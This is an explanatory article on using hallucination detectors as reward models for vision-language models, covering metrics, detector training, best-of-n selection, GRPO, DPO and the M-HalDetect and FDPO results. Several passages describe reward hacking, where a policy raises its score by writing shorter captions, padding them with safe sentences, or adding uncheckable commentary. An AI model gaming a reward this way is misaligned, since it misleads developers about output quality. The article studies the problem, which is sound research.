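# Hallucination Detectors as Reward Models for Vision-Language Models

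## What a hallucination detector is and how it can steer a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Such models caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about screenshots. They also write things that the image does not support, such as mentioning a spoon that is not on the table or calling a blue cup red. Researchers call this hallucination, and it was common in early systems. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) estimated that about 30% of the text from InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, was hallucinated.

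One remedy is to train another model as a detector, which takes the image and the text and estimates whether the image supports the text, or each part of it. Developers can show the flagged errors to a reader. They can also use the detector as a reward model, which is a learned model whose scores are used to choose among another model's outputs or to train that model. The vision-language model being scored is called the policy. Developers hope that a policy with higher scores describes images more faithfully. How far this holds depends on what the detector misses, because a false sentence that it fails to flag scores as well as a true one.

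### From image to text

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then produces the answer from the image vectors and the user's text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) builds on LLaVA, an open model in which the encoder is a pretrained network named CLIP, the connector is a single linear layer, and the language model is Vicuna. InstructBLIP has a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former, which uses the user's instruction to pick out image features before passing them to a Vicuna model with frozen weights.

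In symbols, the model defines a probability for every possible answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the user's text, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's weights. Each new word depends on the image and all the words so far, so a false word near the start becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

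The language model has usually had far more training than the combined system will get. To make the combined system follow requests, developers fine-tune it on questions about images, paired with good answers. This is called instruction tuning. LLaVA used 150,000 such dialogues, while Flan, a text-only collection that Sun and colleagues compare it with, has more than 100 million examples.

### Why the text drifts from the image

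That imbalance suggests that one cause is the model's language priors, its strong expectations about which words go together. A desk with a monitor makes "keyboard" likely whether or not the photograph contains one. Rohrbach, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that captioning systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors driven by these priors. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, looked for signs of this in newer models by measuring attention, the weights that set how much each image patch contributes to the next word. When a model named an object that was really there, attention in the middle layers concentrated on the object. When it named a hallucinated object, attention mostly kept the pattern it had while the model was processing the user's instruction, before it began answering. We would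 expect this if the word came from language priors. But the relationship between attention and hallucination reversed in one of the four models they compared, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Faulty training data is another cause. The dialogues used to train LLaVA were written by a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from captions and object coordinates without seeing the images. Some of what it wrote doesn't match the images, and Sun and colleagues note that automatic filters cannot easily remove these errors. A model fine-tuned on the dialogues is therefore given hallucinations as examples of good answers.

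The last cause would remain even if every training answer were true. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate reference answers by raising the probability it gives them. Suppose a reference answer names a city because its writer could read a sign in the photograph, but the encoder's resolution is too low to preserve the letters. Training still pushes the model to name the city. The people who write the answers cannot tell what the encoder has captured, so over many examples the model is trained to supply details without visual evidence. Sun and colleagues give an example that looks like the result. The image shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. When asked for the gender of the person riding it, LLaVA answered that it was a woman, and a version with better training data answered that it was a man.

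Imitation also never shows the model which of its own answers are wrong. A major reason to use a detector in training is that it can flag those answers.

### Three kinds of error, and how to count them

Imagine a photograph of a living room. A cat lies on a couch. On the table in front of the couch, a blue cup stands to the left of an open laptop, and a potted plant stands in the corner. A model writes:

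> A cat lies on a couch. On the table in front of it, a red cup stands to the right of a laptop, next to a spoon.

The spoon is an object error because there is no spoon in the image. "Red" is an attribute error because it gives a real object the wrong property. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) includes colour, number, size and state among attributes. "To the right of" is a relation error, a false statement about how two real objects are related. These errors need different checks. A program that recognises objects could check for the spoon, but checking the relation requires finding the cup and the laptop and comparing their positions.

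The oldest measure in common use counts only the spoon. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* introduced it under the name CHAIR, with two variants:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Lower is better for both. The ground truth comes from COCO, a collection of photographs for which people have outlined objects from 80 categories and written reference captions. An object counts as present if it appears in either the outlines or the captions. Current models write paragraphs, so recent papers usually compute CHAIR-s per caption. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses a typical set-up of 500 random COCO images and the prompt "Describe this image in detail."

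Recall complements CHAIR-i by measuring the share of the objects in the image that the text mentions. The living room has six objects (cat, couch, table, cup, laptop, plant). The model's caption mentions five of them, so its recall is 5/6. It also mentions one object that isn't there, so its CHAIR-i is 1/6.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | CHAIR-i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's caption | 6 | 1/6 = 17% | 5/6 = 83% |
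| The same without the spoon | 5 | 0% | 5/6 = 83% |
| The model's caption, plus "A potted plant stands in the corner." | 7 | 1/7 = 14% | 6/6 = 100% |
| "A cat." | 1 | 0% | 1/6 = 17% |

Removing the spoon gives the caption a perfect CHAIR-i score, although the cup's colour and position are still wrong. Adding the plant lowers CHAIR-i without correcting anything, because the one false object is now divided by a larger total. "A cat." also gets a perfect CHAIR-i score, and only its low recall shows that it leaves out almost everything in the image.

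*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six techniques that adjust a model while it writes, none of them trained on a detector's score. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, lower CHAIR-s tended to come with lower recall (a correlation of 0.73). The coefficient is rough because it covers so few methods, and two of the six reduced hallucination while keeping recall, though none improved both. CHAIR scores reported without recall are therefore not very informative, for detector-based methods as much as for any other.

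A measure can also count omissions directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares a caption claim by claim with a human reference, and counts the claims the image contradicts separately from the facts the caption leaves out. It does not divide the number of false claims by the caption's length, so padding the caption with safe statements brings no benefit. It lets ambiguous claims pass, so its hallucination count is a low estimate.

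### The other benchmarks

In AMBER, the model describes 1,004 images that have hand-made annotations. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) defines AMBER's metrics. "CHAIR" is the same ratio as CHAIR-i, "Hal" is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, and "Cog" is the share of object mentions that match a list of absent things that the scene makes easy to imagine. AMBER also reports recall, which it calls coverage, and includes a separate set of 14,216 questions about existence, attributes and relations. Object HalBench again uses COCO photographs and the same 80 categories. It reports the share of answers that contain a hallucinated object and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated.

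POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the image, instead of asking for a free description. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026) uses a version with 9,000 questions. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The last group tests language habits most directly. POPE is easy to run and hard to dispute, but Sun and colleagues observed that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes conflict with its description of the same image.

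Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench partly for that reason. It has 96 open questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about things that are not in the image, all written to make the original LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one and a list of what the image contains, then rates it from 0 to 6. Papers report the average rating and the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well here too, so they recommend pairing the benchmark with a test of helpfulness.

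### How current models do

Strong models still make most of their simple mistakes in perception. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers when one language model classified them, and 72% when another did. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Extra reasoning hardly helped with vision. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its reliability by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 on vision tasks.

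The 73% is a share of errors on questions selected because some model had failed them, so it doesn't measure how often models hallucinate in descriptions. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time, wrote captions averaging more than 200 words for 1,000 images, and paid annotators corrected every factual error. The share of captions with at least one hallucination was 26% for natural scenes, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots of software, 88% for film stills and 90% for posters. The images were chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so these rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, but errors in about a quarter of the captions for natural scenes still mean the problem is far from solved.

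Which errors remain matters for anyone who builds a detector. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, split the rates by type, with these results for three models that all have successors by now:

| Model | Object existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
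| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% |

The automatic measure matched human verdicts only about 74% of the time, so small differences mean little, but the columns rank in the same order for each model. CHAIR and Object HalBench measure the kind of error that these models make least often.

### Two ways to train a detector

The direct way is to have people mark which stretches of text are wrong, and to train a classifier on the marks. The classifier usually starts as a copy of a vision-language model, which can already process images. Its developers replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that gives a probability for each label. If an answer has $K$ marked spans, the training minimises

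$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\phi\!\left(c_k \mid I, x, y_{\le e_k}\right)$$

where $c_k$ is the human label of span $k$ ("accurate" or "inaccurate", say), $e_k$ is the position of the span's last token, $y_{\le e_k}$ is the answer up to there, and $\phi$ stands for the detector's weights. The loss is small when the detector gives the human label a high probability.

Such a detector can flag "red cup" without flagging "a cat lies on a couch". Ranking whole answers requires combining its many probabilities into one number. With an average, a single invention barely lowers the score of a long answer. The minimum penalizes that invention more heavily, but it gives an answer with one error much the same score as an answer with five.

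The other way is to show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The detector then assigns each answer a single score $r_\phi(I, x, y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

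Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, and $y_w \succ y_l$ means that a person prefers $y_w$. With equal scores the probability is 50%; with a lead of 2 it is 88%. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection $\mathcal{D}$ of human comparisons. Only differences count. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score by itself has no meaning such as "90% of this is true".

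Comparisons are quicker to collect than marked spans, but they carry less information. A comparison doesn't show that "spoon" was the error. The detector has to learn this from many pairs, and if the better answers are also longer or more confident, length and confidence will raise the score too. Annotators may also judge more than one quality. Sun and colleagues asked theirs to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations and, where neither had any, the more helpful one, so a single score combines both criteria.

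In both approaches, the examples need to resemble the errors the policy actually makes. Planted errors are easy to produce, since a language model can insert thousands of them into true captions. Wang and colleagues compared planted errors with real ones by asking existing models to mark the wrong words in a caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on planted errors, on a scale where 1 means marking all the wrong words and no others. On real errors it scored 0.12, and the best model scored 0.13. A detector that looks excellent on planted errors may therefore be nearly useless on real ones, though these were general models following a prompt, and a specially trained detector may do better.

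### Filtering, selecting and guiding

A detector can be used to filter the data before the policy is trained, by scoring every training answer and dropping the worst. Sun and colleagues tried this with their own reward model, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's dialogues. Scores on a general test of answer quality were between 81.2 and 81.8, and results on MMHal-Bench and POPE barely changed. They suspect that their reward model was too weak and that filtering gives the policy no negative feedback. Filtering removes bad examples but doesn't mark any of the policy's own sentences as wrong.

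Best-of-n selection leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r_\phi(I, x, y), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, x)$$

Several papers call this rejection sampling. It requires generating $n$ times as much text, and it can only select from answers the policy already produces. If one answer in ten is free of hallucination and the samples are independent, 16 samples include at least one such answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. A detector that never errs would therefore pick a hallucination-free answer 81% of the time. An imperfect detector would do so less often, because it sometimes scores a false answer higher.

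Reward-guided decoding applies the score earlier, while the policy is still generating the answer. The policy generates several candidates for the next sentence, the system keeps the one with the best score, and the policy continues from there. This can stop a false sentence before later ones build on it. However, the detector must score unfinished text, which it may do badly if it was trained only on complete answers.

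### Training the policy on the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective, which Sun and colleagues also adopt, is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,x)\big)\Big]$$

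$\mathcal{D}$ is now a collection of images and prompts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the policy has not changed and grows as the policy gives more probability to text that was improbable under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalized.

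The KL penalty is there to limit reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. In the living room example, if a detector's score reflects only false claims, the caption "A cat." gets a perfect score, so a policy can raise its reward by describing less and less. The KL penalty discourages this because the starting policy almost never writes two-word captions. However, it doesn't prevent it, and it penalizes an equally large move towards accurate detail just as much. The reward rises in both cases, so it can't reveal the problem either. Detecting it takes an independent judge, a person or model that evaluates the result and played no part in the reward.

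Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the reward model gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage, which Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, write as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

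where $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation. The update makes every token of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A limit on the size of each step and a KL penalty keep the changes gradual. Four captions with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. So do four captions with rewards 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. The division by the standard deviation removes the scale, so where the captions are equally good and the detector's scores differ only by noise, the noise produces updates of full size. The advantage also belongs to the whole answer. In a caption with a negative one, "a cat lies on a couch" becomes less probable along with "spoon".

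Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution, $\pi^{*}(y\mid I,x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\, e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy: $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

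$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is again a set of pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred text and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one. $g_\theta(y)$ is the reward that the policy implies for a text $y$, without the term that cancels. $\sigma$, $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are defined as before. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of $y_w$ more than that of $y_l$, relative to their starting values. It can also fall when both probabilities fall, as long as that of $y_l$ falls faster.

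DPO has no explicit reward model, so a detector influences training through the preference pairs. It can decide which of two sampled answers is preferred, or find false phrases for another model to correct, with the corrected text as $y_w$ and the original as $y_l$. Either way, the pairs are finished before training begins, so a person can check them for the detector's mistakes first, and those mistakes don't change during training. In reinforcement learning, the detector scores new answers at every step, and the policy's answers drift towards those it has scored highly, including any it scored highly by mistake.

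## M-HalDetect: selecting answers with a detector trained on human labels

Gunjal and colleagues at the data-labelling company Scale AI published one of the first complete versions of this approach in August 2023. They asked people to mark the false parts of 16,000 image descriptions, trained a detector on the marks, and used its scores to choose among InstructBLIP's answers. In a separate experiment, they trained InstructBLIP directly on the human marks. People then rated the resulting text, so the detector's scores can be compared with human judgements of the same runs.

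### The labelled descriptions

The M-HalDetect dataset starts from 4,000 photographs in COCO's 2014 validation set. Gunjal and colleagues avoided the training set because a model that had already seen those images might reproduce what it had memorised. For each photograph, they gave InstructBLIP a randomly chosen request for a description and sampled four answers at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at temperature 0 it always chooses the most probable one. At first they took the requests from InstructBLIP's own training data, but the answers were too similar, so they added prompts of their own. Descriptions of 3,200 images went into the training set and those of the other 800 into the test set.

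Ten annotators, who had each scored at least 85% on a training course, divided the answers into spans and labelled each span. If the caption of the living room had ended with "The room has a calm, homely feel," an annotator would have marked "a cat lies on a couch" as accurate and "next to a spoon" as inaccurate. The final sentence would have counted as analysis, the label for interpretation that nobody can check against the image. Analysis that was implausible for the image counted as inaccurate. Annotators could choose "unsure" as a last resort, and any words they left unmarked counted as accurate.

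These judgements are not always clear-cut. Two of the authors independently labelled descriptions of the same ten images, and disagreed mostly over whether a span was accurate or analysis, and whether it was accurate or inaccurate. For example, if a caption calls a blue cup red, one person might mark only "red" as inaccurate and another might mark the whole phrase. In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) put the agreement between annotators at about 86%, based on the figures Gunjal and colleagues reported. We should not expect a detector trained on such labels to match them much more often than that.

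The public release is a little smaller than the original, with 10,979 descriptions for training and 3,164 for testing. Researchers still use it as a test set. *VIB-Probe* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate a detector that works from a model's internal states.

### The detector

The detector is a copy of InstructBLIP with a new classification layer, trained with the span loss given earlier. It judges all spans in a description in one pass. Gunjal and colleagues trained the language model together with the new layer and froze the rest. When they trained only the new layer, accuracy dropped by around 20%, so InstructBLIP's existing features were not enough for a single layer to separate true text from false.

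They built versions for whole sentences and for the spans that annotators had marked. A sentence counted as inaccurate if any part of it was inaccurate or unsure. Each version came with either two labels, where analysis counts as accurate, or three, where analysis has its own label. Accuracy on the test images was as follows:

| Unit of text | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
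| Span marked by a person | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The three-label detectors score lower because their task is harder. Merging their "accurate" and "analysis" predictions afterwards brings their scores to about the same level as those of the two-label detectors.

The span detector's 83.9% accuracy is close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other, but a person must first mark where each span begins and ends. Nobody does this for a new answer, so Gunjal and colleagues could not use the span detector to select answers, and treated its accuracy as an upper bound. Whitehead and colleagues later trained detectors on the same data to label every token, so the detectors had to find the spans themselves. A predicted span counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped sufficiently with the human one. Their best detector reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed spans and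 false alarms, of 31.5%. When they gave their detectors the human spans, the best result was 81.6%. The two figures average over the labels differently, but that can't explain a gap of this size, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the errors.

The same experiments also tested planted errors. Whitehead and colleagues took captions whose phrases had been matched to regions of the image, used a text-only model to replace some of the phrases, and trained detectors on the altered captions before training them on human labels. With 500 human-labelled descriptions, this extra step raised the F1 score of their largest LLaVA-1.6 detector from 18.0% to 25.3%. With 10,000, it made no difference to that detector, and smaller ones gained about one point. Planted errors therefore seem to be a useful substitute for human labels when those are scarce, but to add almost nothing once there are plenty.

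That leaves the sentence detector as the practical option, but at 79.2% accuracy it misjudges about one sentence in five. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge every sentence of a five-sentence description correctly only 31% of the time. More labels of the same sort would probably not have helped much, since in one set of training runs accuracy rose only from 73.8% with a quarter of the data to 74.9% with all of it. The advantage of specialised training was also gone by 2024, when Whitehead and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to do the sentence task and got a weighted F1 score of 79.6%, against 78.4% for the original detector.

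### From sentence verdicts to one score

Best-of-n selection needs a single number for each answer. Let $p_j$ be the detector's probability that sentence $j$ is inaccurate, in a description of $S$ sentences. Gunjal and colleagues used

$$s = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\log(1-p_j)$$

Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. In the notation used earlier for reward models, the reward is $-s$. The quantity $e^{-s}$ is the geometric mean, across sentences, of the probability that a sentence is free of hallucination. A score of 0.97 corresponds to a mean probability of 38%, and a score of 0.26 to 77%.

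The logarithm penalizes a sentence that the detector confidently flags as hallucinated more heavily than a plain average would. A sentence with a 90% chance of being free of hallucination adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a 10% chance adds 2.30, about as much as 22 of the first kind.

Dividing by $S$ undoes some of this. A description with four sentences at 90% and one at 10% scores 0.54. Adding five more sentences at 90% improves the score to 0.33, although the hallucination is still there. Padding lowers CHAIR-i in the same way.

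In their first trials, Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that the two-label detector penalised hallucinations as intended but gave very high marks to analysis. They suggest that harmless analysis is much easier to recognise than a correct factual description. The detector can assign a very high probability that "the room has a calm feel" will not count as an error, because nothing in the image contradicts it. To assign the same probability to the claim that the cup stands to the left of the laptop, it has to locate both. If it gives the remark about the room 99% and the true statement about the cup 80%, the remark adds 0.01 to the sum and the statement 0.22. Selection on this score therefore favours answers with more commentary and less description.

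Gunjal and colleagues therefore used the three-label sentence detector for all their selection experiments. They reported that the bias was less of a problem there, but it may not have gone away. They define the score as the probability of no hallucination, which seems to include the probability of "analysis". If so, a sentence that the detector confidently labels as analysis still gets a nearly perfect score.

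### Choosing among 16 or 64 answers

To test whether descriptions with better scores were more truthful, Gunjal and colleagues had people label descriptions generated for 50 further COCO images, following the same instructions as for the dataset. They measured the share of truthful words, excluding analysis. They had considered using GPT-4 as a judge, but its public interface did not yet accept images, so it would have had to work from captions and object coordinates. When they examined such ratings, they found that GPT-4 often missed hallucinations and marked down correct descriptions.

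| InstructBLIP's answer | Detector's score (lower is better) | Truthful share, human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer at temperature 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Best of 16 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Worst of 64 | 1.76 | 0.53 |

With 64 answers to choose from, the hallucinated share fell from 29% to 13%, a 55% reduction. With 16 answers, it fell by 38%.

The last row is the most informative about the detector, because the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 64 answers differ in truthfulness by 34 percentage points. If the scores had been noise, the two would have been about equally truthful. InstructBLIP could evidently produce both more and less truthful answers, and the detector could distinguish them on images it had not seen in training.

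The comparison with the single answer may understate how much selection helped. Gunjal and colleagues expect InstructBLIP to hallucinate least at temperature 0, but selection needs randomly sampled candidates, because at temperature 0 they would all be identical. So the average candidate was probably worse than 0.71.

But fifty images is a small sample. Suppose the truthful share varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.03 for an average over 50 descriptions and about 0.04 for the difference between two such averages, or somewhat less when both methods describe the same images. The rise from 0.71 to 0.87 would then be far too large to be chance, but the step from 0.82 to 0.87, which takes four times as much computation, could be chance. The detector's own score showed diminishing returns as the number of candidates grew, and Gunjal and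 colleagues also considered selection too slow for practical use.

### Fine-grained DPO

Training the policy removes the need to generate dozens of answers for each one a user sees. Ordinary DPO needs pairs of texts in which one is better, but M-HalDetect has only labelled spans. Gunjal and colleagues therefore changed the loss to take one span at a time, and called the result fine-grained direct preference optimization (FDPO).

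DPO's expression for the reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a prompt-only term, can also be applied to a single span $u_k$. Its "prompt" $h_k$ is then everything that comes before it: the image, the user's request and the description so far. Write

$$\rho_k = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_k\mid h_k)}$$

This is zero before training, positive if training has made the span more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. Ordinary DPO would now subtract the $\rho$ of a worse text from the $\rho$ of a better one. FDPO has no second text, so it compares $\rho_k$ with zero, and reverses the sign for spans that should become rarer:

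$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, d_k\, \rho_k)\big], \qquad d_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the span is accurate} \\ -1 & \text{if the span is inaccurate}\end{cases}$$

Spans with any other label can be left out of the loss.

With a single span, nothing cancels the prompt-only term, so FDPO drops it. The proof that DPO leads to the best solution of the KL-penalised objective therefore does not apply to FDPO, which is better regarded as a plausible training rule with the same form.

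Its gradient shows how the rule behaves. For one span, a training step moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_k = d_k\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, d_k\,\rho_k)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_k\mid h_k)$$

The sign $d_k$ determines whether the span becomes more or less probable, and the factor after it sets the strength of the update. Within a single caption, "a cat lies on a couch" becomes more probable while "next to a spoon" becomes less probable. GRPO with one reward per answer would have moved both in the same direction. Gunjal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the strength starts at 0.25 for every span. Once the probability of "next to a spoon" has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the strength is down to 0.12, and it keeps shrinking. This keeps the policy from drifting without limit, much as a KL penalty would.

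The trained model's truthful share was 0.83 at temperature 0, against 0.71 before training, so it hallucinated 41% less. At temperature 1 its share was 0.75, still above the untrained model's at temperature 0. One answer from the trained model was about as truthful as the best of 16 from the original. The best of 64 was more truthful still, which did not surprise Gunjal and colleagues, because selection can draw on anything the model can write about a new image, while FDPO learns only from a fixed set of old answers.

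FDPO trains the model directly on human labels, without the detector, so the trained model is a useful comparison for judging how far to trust the detector's scores.

### Why penalising analysis backfired

In the run that reached 0.83, the loss ignored spans of analysis. Gunjal and colleagues also tried training the model to avoid analysis, giving it $d_k=-1$ like inaccurate spans, which seems sensible if the goal is text that a reader can check against the image. The truthful share was 0.70 at temperature 0, no better than without any training, and 0.58 at temperature 1. Since the human measure excludes analysis, the descriptive text must itself have been less truthful than in the other run.

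Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the answers became longer. InstructBLIP often closes a description with a sentence of analysis and then produces the token that ends the text. Training against the closing sentence also makes the model less likely to end the text this way. The model keeps describing after it has covered what it can see, and fills the extra sentences with guesses. For example, if an answer has 80 words of description, 24 of them wrong, followed by 20 words of analysis, the hallucinated share of the description is 30%. If the model replaces the analysis with 20 more words of description and gets half of them wrong, the share rises to 34%, even though the first 80 words have not changed.

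An experiment on a different model makes the suspicion more credible. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) ranked LLaVA's training examples by their effect on the model's tendency to end its text. They removed the fifth of the data that did least to discourage stopping and trained the model on the rest. The average training text was almost as long as before, but the model's captions lengthened from 57.8 to 100.6, and CHAIR-s rose from 35.4% to 46.6%. Longer captions have more chances to contain an error, so some increase was inevitable. But CHAIR-i, a rate per object mentioned, also rose, from 13.8% to 18.9%, so the extra text was less reliable than the text before it. Removing the fifth that most discouraged stopping had the opposite effect, shortening captions to 45.5 and lowering CHAIR-i to 10.6%. Recall also fell, from 64.8% to 58.9%, so the model left out more of what was in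 the images.

Length alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate. When Yue and colleagues removed a random fifth of the data, caption length rose to 68.9, but CHAIR-i fell to 11.8%. Their work shows that a model that has trouble stopping can hallucinate more. This explanation fits what happened to InstructBLIP, but confirming it would require the lengths of InstructBLIP's answers with and without the penalty.

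Whatever the exact mechanism, the penalty affected text it was not meant to target. Both runs used the same annotator labels, but the results differed because the labels were used differently in training.

### Answers from other models

A detector is of limited use if it works only on the model whose errors it learned, so Gunjal and colleagues also tried theirs, without further training, on answers from LLaVA and mPLUG-OWL, another open model from 2023. The table compares a single answer at temperature 0 with the best of 16. The last two columns are calculated from their published scores.

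| Policy | Truthful share, single answer | Truthful share, best of 16 | Hallucination removed | Fall in detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.82 | 38% | 63% |
| LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.834 | 15% | 58% |
| mPLUG-OWL | 0.476 | 0.707 | 44% | 53% |

Gunjal and colleagues report a 57% reduction in hallucination for mPLUG-OWL, and the abstract in the AAAI proceedings repeats the figure. But in their table, the hallucinated share fell from 52.4% to 29.3%, a reduction of 44%. The truthful share rose by 49% of its starting value and the detector's score fell by 53%, so neither of those changes explains the figure either. The same table does match the reported reductions of 15% for LLaVA and 55% for InstructBLIP, so the 57% seems likely to be a slip or an outdated number, and 44% is the safer figure.

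Even at 44%, the transfer to mPLUG-OWL is impressive, though the model started from a very low level. Selection brought it to about where InstructBLIP had been without selection. LLaVA had less room to improve, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it began so high because its developers had trained it specifically to write detailed descriptions. Oddly, LLaVA's detector score improved by about as much, proportionally, as the other two models' scores did, but its human rating changed by only 0.029, which is within the range of chance for 50 images.

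One possible reason is that the detector had not learned to recognise the kinds of errors LLaVA still made. Later evidence gives this some support. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) noted that M-HalDetect covers the errors of only one model, and collected human verdicts on about 104,000 sentences from a range of captioning models. General vision-language models then rated each sentence. The ratings were scored by AUROC, which can be read as the chance that a correct sentence gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 reached 85% on captions from ShareGPT, a weak captioner that hallucinated in 26.6% of its sentences. On captions from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 reached 60%, and none of the 21 detectors tested scored above 62%.

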